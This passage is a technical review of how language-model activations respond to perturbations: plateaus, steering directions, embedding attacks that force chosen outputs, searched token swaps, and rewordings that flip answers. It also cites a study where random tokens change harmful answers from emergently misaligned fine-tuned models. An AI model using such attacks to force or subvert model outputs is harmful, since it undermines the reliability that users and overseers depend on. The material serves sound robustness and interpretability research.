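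They then rotated the activations of ten new prompts from the first class towards the second, at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and at layer 7 of Qwen 3 1.7B, and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. For comparison, they rotated the same activations along ten autoencoder features and along differences between the activations of random web texts.

In all five plotted combinations of model and concept, the contrastive directions left the plateau at much smaller angles than the other directions. The autoencoder features mostly behaved like random directions. For English to Mandarin in Gemma, the gap remained when the researchers added the direction instead of rotating, when they measured the change in output by KL divergence or by the angle between outputs, and when they started from layer 8, where the plateaus were weaker.

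One of the researchers reported in the comments that, in Qwen, turning English activations about 20 degrees towards Mandarin made about 80% of the output tokens Mandarin. The text began to change at about the same angle as the internal response, so along this direction the edge of the plateau does mark a change that people would recognise.

The sample was small, and the follow-up by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggests that the difference is less uniform than the typical curves imply. In Gemma, rotating towards a wealth or gender direction had more effect than rotating in unstructured random directions for at least 63% of starting activations at every angle, but not for all of them.

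They also searched for the directions with the highest exponents (their measure of how strongly a network favours two directions over mixtures of them) to see whether these were features. In these preliminary experiments, they found many directions that otherwise didn't behave like features. A high exponent therefore doesn't guarantee that a direction carries a concept, even if concept directions have high exponents.

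### Error correction and a simpler account

Heimersheim and Mendel designed their experiments to test the explanation mentioned earlier, that a network suppresses weak features to limit interference. They call this suppression error correction. They assumed that a natural activation uses roughly 100 of about 20,000 features. A random change would then be spread thinly over many inactive features, and the network would ignore it.

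Suppose that an inactive feature has no effect on the network until its strength reaches 7, and that the 20,000 feature directions are nearly unrelated. A random change of length 38 typically adds about 38/√768, or 1.4, to each feature's strength. The largest of the 20,000 additions is about four times that, or 5.5, which is still below the threshold. A random change would need a length of almost 50 to switch on its first feature, while a change directly along one feature needs a length of only 7.

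The same arithmetic may explain why random starting points have no plateau. An unstructured random vector of length 56 puts about five features over the threshold and another two dozen within 1 of it, so even a small change will switch a feature on or off.

In a comment on the 2024 report, Lawrence Chan objected that the results don't require superposition. A model that predicts well has to make similar predictions for slightly different texts, so its output can't change much around natural activations. And if the model uses information from only a few directions, a random change will mostly miss them. Heimersheim agreed that the experiments don't show whether the model uses superposition, but replied that Chan had explained why a good model should be insensitive to small changes without explaining how its layers achieve this. Chan's account does seem to leave the mechanism unexplained, but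 it is enough to predict the plateaus.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) gives more direct evidence that later layers counteract a change. In one experiment, a vector was added to the residual stream and followed through the later layers. The disturbed stream's direction moved closer to that of the undisturbed stream, and the component along the added vector shrank exponentially. Dilution could partly explain the first result, since later layers add large vectors to both streams, but it wouldn't shrink the component along the added vector. Finlayson and colleagues saw something similar with artificial activations, which also shrank. An activation shrinks only if a layer's output points against it, which is very unlikely by chance in so many dimensions. After more layers, the growth of the artificial activations approached that of natural ones.

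### Image networks near their training data

The claim about location also holds for at least some image classifiers, since Novak and colleagues found that a digit classifier was less sensitive near its training images than far from any data. They measured sensitivity along loops through the input space, each joining three training images. Between those images, sensitivity was higher on loops that joined images of different digits than on loops that joined images of the same digit.

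This difference could be semantic, but Novak and colleagues note that it could also come from distance to the data. A blend of two 3s still looks roughly like a 3, whereas a blend of a 3 and a 7 looks like neither, so the loops between different digits probably stray further from the data. As with the steep stretches between prompts, the meaning changes as the path leaves the manifold, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

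They measured the sensitivity of the probabilities, which is close to zero wherever the network is very confident. KL divergence has the same problem. But they also counted how often units inside the network switched state along each loop, and that count fell near the training images too, so confidence alone can't explain the result.

Low sensitivity didn't mean that the label was right, so a network can misclassify an image even on a very flat plateau. Some misclassified images had a sensitivity many orders of magnitude below that of correctly classified ones, although the most sensitive images were mostly misclassified.

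### Large off-manifold changes that stay on the plateau

The GPT-2 results count against the claim about direction. A plateau that survives a random change of length 38 must extend far off the manifold, unless the manifold fills nearly all of the 768 dimensions. If the manifold had 100 dimensions near a given activation, an unstructured random change of that length would end about 35 away from it. Changes with matching covariance probably stay somewhat closer, but they lead towards vectors that Giglemiani and colleagues distinguished from natural activations by their weaker plateaus.

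*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random vector to an activation almost surely gives a vector that no prompt produces. This is weaker than it sounds, because prompts are sequences of tokens from a finite list. Their activations are therefore separate points, and almost any random change will miss them all. The theorem doesn't establish how far the new vector is from the nearest natural activation, so the length of the change matters here.

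The same conclusion follows if plateaus come from a mechanism that returns activations to the manifold, a possibility Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim raise. If the layers undo small off-manifold changes, the output stays nearly constant in exactly the directions where, according to the claim about direction, it shouldn't.

The model's output isn't especially flat along the manifold either. Its answer changed steadily along the curved path between weekdays that Wurgaft and colleagues used. But Srinivas and colleagues found that ordinary training left an image classifier more sensitive off the manifold than along it.

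A defender can therefore say that plateaus surround natural activations in GPT-2, but not that they end as soon as a path leaves the manifold. Most off-manifold changes near such an activation have very little effect, so a nearby off-manifold jump would be an exception.

Random tests can't rule out such exceptions. If 1,000 random changes of a given length cause no jump, the share of directions that cause one is probably below 0.3%. But in 768 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in 10⁴⁰ lies within 60 degrees of any particular direction, so the test would almost certainly miss a jump even if every direction in that cone led to one. Averages also hide rare jumps, and Lee and Heimersheim acknowledge that their reliance on average KL divergence may oversimplify how the network responds.

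Heimersheim and Mendel measured how sensitivity varies between neighbouring directions. They mixed a direction towards another natural activation with two random directions and, for each mixture, found the angle at which the KL divergence reached 0.5. This angle was smallest for the unmixed natural direction and grew as they mixed in more of the random ones. They noted that they had tested only two of several hundred ways to turn away from the natural direction, and expected some of the others to lead to even more sensitive directions.

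## Small changes that redirect language models

Random tests would almost certainly miss a jump that lies in only a few directions. Finding one in a language model therefore requires a search for the most damaging change, as with image classifiers. The search can alter vectors, which can change by arbitrarily small amounts, or text, where the smallest edit adds, removes or replaces a whole token.

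### How far apart tokens are

A language model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the distances between embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small language model with 30,522 tokens, measuring distance as the largest difference between corresponding numbers in the two vectors. The closest two tokens are 0.030 apart, and a typical token is 0.106 from its nearest neighbour. Changing each number in an embedding by 0.001 therefore moves it a thirtieth of the distance between the closest two tokens. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that only a small fraction of token swaps change the embedding little enough to have a negligible effect on the output.

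An edit that readers barely notice can also cause a large change inside the network. *Latent Undertow* (2026) describes neighbouring-key typos that replace one token with another. At the position of the typo, the activation turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average across three models while its length stayed about the same, so it moved by 0.73 to 0.94 times its own length. In GPT-2, a rotation of about 40 degrees in a random direction was enough to start changing the output. The typo's effect on later positions was much smaller, falling below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens.

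A typo that changes a model's answer is weak evidence about how close the nearest jump in its output is. Typos are also less clear cases than adversarial photographs. A point halfway between two token embeddings usually matches no token, so it is unclear what the text would mean there.

### What control over one vector can dictate

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, searched for changes to the embeddings of a few tokens that would make a model continue with a particular text. Both the prompt and the target text were strings of random tokens. The search succeeded if the model ranked each target token first in turn. For each model, Fort recorded the target length at which half of the searches succeeded, and found that it grew in proportion to the number of embeddings under attack:

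t_max = κ · a

Here a is the number of embeddings the attacker can change, and κ is the number of output tokens that each one can dictate. To compare models, Fort converted both sides into bits. An embedding consists of d numbers of 16 bits each, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂V bits. The number of input bits needed per output bit is then

χ = 16d / (κ · log₂V)

| Pythia model (parameters) | d | κ | χ |
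|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, for example, one embedding holds 32,768 bits and can dictate 128.4 tokens, which take about 2,005 bits.

Fort attributes adversarial examples to a mismatch between the number of input and output dimensions. In a space of d dimensions, about d + 1 regions can meet at a point. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions and only ten classes, so all ten classes can lie close to the same image. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000ᵗ possible continuations of t tokens, and as t grows, most of them can't be close to any given activation. The longest continuation an attacker can control should therefore be proportional to d, which the table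 roughly supports. But κ was lower in the largest Pythia model than in the next largest, and controlling Microsoft's Phi-1 took 49 input bits per output bit. The explanation also concerns which continuations an attacker can reach, not how far away they are.

Fort put no limit on the size of the changes and left size-limited attacks to future work. The search settings suggest that the changes were large. Fort used Adam, a standard optimisation method, with a learning rate of 0.1 for 300 steps. Adam's first step normally moves every number by about the learning rate, so a single step is roughly as large as the distance between neighbouring tokens in BERT-tiny. This is only a rough guide, because Pythia's embeddings may have a different scale. Fort's results are strong evidence that a few vectors can control a long output, but they don't show that a jump lies close to a natural activation. The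 nearest boundary could still be far closer than the size of Fort's changes suggests, because forcing a particular random token is much harder than replacing the top token with any other.

Fort also attacked the smallest Pythia model by changing input tokens instead of embeddings, trying every token in the vocabulary at each attacked position. Controlling one output token took about eight input tokens, whereas changing one embedding could control 24 output tokens. Per bit, however, tokens were more effective, needing 8.3 input bits per output bit compared with 21.7 for embeddings. Fort attributes this to the model having learned to respond to tokens, not arbitrary vectors. This fits the evidence from GPT-2 that most changes that move off the data manifold have little effect.

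### Eight hundred perpendicular directions with one effect

A 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model, showed that many directions in a model's activation space can have the same effect. A researcher first found a vector of length 7 that, when added to the activations at layer 8, made the model answer in code, even for a request unrelated to programming. The researcher then searched for more vectors with the same effect on layer 16, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. About 800 of them made the model write code, in a space of 2,048 dimensions.

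The model might have 800 separate representations of code, or the search might have found directions that natural text never uses. A simpler possibility is that every vector contains a little of one shared direction. For perpendicular vectors, the squared cosines of their angles with that direction can't add up to more than 1, so if 800 vectors share it equally, each cosine is at most 1/√800, or 0.035. The later vectors had a length of about 20, so each could move the activation by up to 0.7 along the shared direction, and the other 99.9% of its squared length would be irrelevant.

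A follow-up test supports this explanation. The model gave its normal answer when the researcher added the average of 20 code vectors, but averaging perpendicular vectors produces a shorter vector. When the researcher scaled such averages up to the length of a single code vector, the model wrote code again. Rescaled averages of vectors that made the model produce science and maths problems worked only some of the time, so a shared direction may not explain every behaviour.

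If the 800 vectors share a direction, the switch to code is a poor example of a non-semantic jump, since each vector moves the activation towards the model's category of code. If they don't, many unrelated directions lead to the same change of output, much as dozens of directions lead to a wrong label in image classifiers. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that the change happens close to the original activation, because the search had no penalty on length and the later vectors lost their effect when the researcher shortened them to a length of 7.

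### Bounded changes and near-ties

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, came closer to the usual definition of an adversarial example. They limited how much each number in a question's embeddings could change, so that every vector still corresponded to its original token. The model gave its answer before its explanation, and they searched for changes that would disrupt the explanation but not the answer. They report that under this method and another that inserts tokens, models often kept the correct answer but gave inconsistent or nonsensical reasoning.

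The first method leaves the question's text unchanged, so it is good evidence that a small continuous change can redirect a long output without a change of meaning. It is weaker evidence of a sharp transition, because an explanation has many tokens, and one different word near the start can lead to a different text even if no single prediction changed much. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) describes a similar use of Goodfellow's one-step attack on embeddings, but to find which generated tokens lose the most probability rather than the shortest change that would replace one.

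If two tokens are almost tied, even a rounding error can change which comes first. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, created such a tie for the prompt "The capital of France is". They tested a grid of changes to the embedding, none larger than 10⁻⁸ along either axis. Neighbouring points on the grid had different top tokens about 16% of the time, and the points formed around 800 separate regions. These flips cross a decision boundary without a sharp transition, because the two probabilities are almost equal on both sides.

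Islam and colleagues also moved the embeddings of ordinary prompts in extremely small steps. Because of rounding, the final vector usually stayed exactly the same but occasionally jumped. Dividing each jump by the step size gave average slopes between 260,000 and 8.8 million, but the largest total movement they report was 0.015. Plateaus and jumps can therefore be an artefact of computer arithmetic, and a steep slope is poor evidence of a sharp transition unless the total change is also large.

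The distance to the nearest boundary is easy to calculate only after the last layer, where each token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final vector. If the top token's score exceeds another's by m, and their weight vectors are w₁ and w₂, the distance to a tie is m/‖w₁ − w₂‖. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) proposes a related "safety margin", the distance the final vector can move before the predicted probabilities change too much.

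Even after the network's last layer, the length of a change can be a poor guide to its effect on the prediction. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) studied changes in the directions that move the scores least. On average, these changes altered the prediction several times as much as random changes did. This is possible because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a small shift between the leading tokens' scores can change which token ranks first. These measurements can't locate the edge of a plateau inside the network, since no layers follow the change that could create one.

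### Searched and random token swaps

For discrete changes, a fair test compares an edit found by search with a random edit of the same size. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, ran this comparison on 300 Wikipedia passages with four GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models. They picked up to 5% or 30% of the token positions at random. At each position, they used the gradient of the loss to shortlist 50 replacements and kept the one that increased the loss most. For comparison, they put random tokens in the same positions.

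In the smallest GPT-2 model, the average loss per token was 3.92 on the original passages. Replacing 5% of the tokens raised it to 5.38 when the replacements were found by search and 4.81 when they were random. Replacing 30% raised it to 11.03 and 8.52, respectively. Replacements found by search also raised the loss more than random ones in the other five models.

The searched swaps in that GPT-2 model thus raised the loss about 1.6 times as much as the random ones. This advantage seems small next to the one in images, where a worst-case change can be dozens of times shorter than a random one, although the first ratio compares loss and the second compares length. A random token is already a large change, which leaves less for a search to add. Chan and colleagues also searched only for replacement tokens, not for the most vulnerable positions.

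Part of the increase in loss probably comes from the replaced tokens themselves, because the loss appears to include them and a token that doesn't fit its context is hard to predict. The text that the model generates from the passage is a better guide to how the replacements affect its processing of the rest. Tokens chosen by search changed this text modestly more than random ones did. With 5% of the tokens replaced, the edit distance between the texts generated from the original and altered passages was 25% of their length for tokens chosen by search and 18% for random ones. With 30% replaced, it was 64% and 57%.

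### Meaningless additions and paraphrases

An edit can also leave a question intact and add only meaningless text. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, appended one or a few random tokens to eight questions, sampling 200 such additions. They put the questions to models that fine-tuning had made prone to harmful answers. Another model rated the harmfulness of 30 answers to each version from 0 to 100. The average ratings had a spread of 52 to 74 points, depending on the fine-tuned model.

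If "spread" means the gap between the highest and lowest averages, some of it is due to chance. Suppose, for illustration, that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 35 points. An average of 30 ratings then has a standard deviation of 6.4, and the highest and lowest of 200 such averages would typically be 35 points apart even if the added tokens had no effect. The reported spreads are larger, so the tokens probably affect the ratings.

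Distance in activation space hardly predicted these changes. Li and colleagues measured how far each prompt's activation was from the average activation of the fine-tuning data. This distance predicted harmfulness well across prompts with different meanings, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, but the correlation was only −0.06 to −0.12 across versions of the same question with different added tokens. A direction fitted to the ratings of other prompts predicted harmfulness much better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

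The pattern was similar for paraphrases, with correlations of −0.23 to 0.07 for distance and 0.33 to 0.42 for the fitted direction. All these figures come from averages over groups of prompts, so the correlation for single prompts is probably weaker. They suggest that the direction an activation moves in can matter more than how far it moves, even when the question's meaning stays the same. They don't show whether the behaviour changes suddenly at any point.

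### Rewording within natural text

Some of these cases can be dismissed as lying off the data manifold, because people seldom write passages in which 30% of the words are random, or questions that end in a stray token. In GPT-2, swaps found by search at the 30% level also increased the estimated dimension of the activations more than random swaps did, which fits the idea that they lead further from natural text. Typos and paraphrases are harder to dismiss because they are common in ordinary text.

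Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, provide the best evidence on ordinary rewording. They tested Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B on 500 multiple-choice questions, each in its original form and six rewritten forms. Some rewrites changed the sentence structure, and others added a red herring. On rewrites of questions that each model had answered correctly in their original form, Qwen gave a wrong answer in 193 of 2,394 cases (8.1%) and Gemma in 185 of 2,568 (7.2%).

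Some rewrites may have changed the meaning of a question, but a separate test on Qwen, with different questions, suggests that this is not the usual cause of the errors. Hu and colleagues presented the answer options in four orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused an error in at least one order, 28 did so in only one, and none did in all four. If a rewrite had changed the meaning, the order of the options should have made little difference. These results are strong evidence that language models can change their answers between two natural texts with the same meaning.

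Many of these changes may not be sharp, though. In Qwen, the correct answer's lead over the next best option in the original question predicted errors with a score of 0.869 (guessing scores 0.5). When the lead is small, a slight change in the output is enough to flip the answer.

Hu and colleagues also tried to predict the errors by assuming that the slope of the scores at the original activation would stay the same over the whole distance that the rewrite moved the activation. This estimate scored only 0.683 and almost never predicted that a rewrite would cross the boundary. The same method would also fail on the toy network's plateau, where the slope is almost zero.

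The direction of the change mattered here too. For 37 errors in the test with reordered options, Hu and colleagues shifted the output of one attention block in the direction from the rewritten question to the original. This corrected 16 of them, while random changes of the same size corrected none in 148 attempts.

### The comparison that is still missing

To test whether language models have the same weakness as image classifiers, a researcher would need to start inside a plateau and compare the distance to the nearest jump in any direction with the distance to the jump on the way to another prompt. Both paths should be in the same layer and keep the length of the activation constant. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

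Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim came closest. Besides concept directions, they tested directions that an automatic search found to cause the largest change in a later layer. These had a median exponent of 2.16, compared with 1.97 for the directions in which natural activations vary most, so they seem slightly privileged in the network, as concept directions do. But the exponent doesn't depend on how far an activation has to move in each direction. They also took the median response over 30 activations, which would hide a nearby jump that occurs from only one of them.

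Janiak et al. and Finlayson et al. have already done the other half of the comparison by measuring jumps between prompts, but they chose their directions from data or at random. In the random directions Finlayson et al. tried, the output changed fastest very far from the natural activation, at about 90 degrees.

The square-root rule gives a rough idea of the shortest distance to a jump that a search might find in GPT-2. The steepest change there came after an average distance of about 26 towards a random vector and 21 towards a natural activation from another prompt. If the edge of the plateau were nearly flat, the shortest distance to it in 768 dimensions would be about 26/√768, or 0.9, which is less than a twentieth of the distance to the jump between prompts. The shortest distance could be much longer if the edge is strongly curved, as it may be, especially if the network suppresses each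 weak feature separately. A measured distance near 0.9 would mean that GPT-2, much like an image classifier, has jumps far closer than those between prompts, while one near 20 would mean that hardly any jump is closer than those between prompts.
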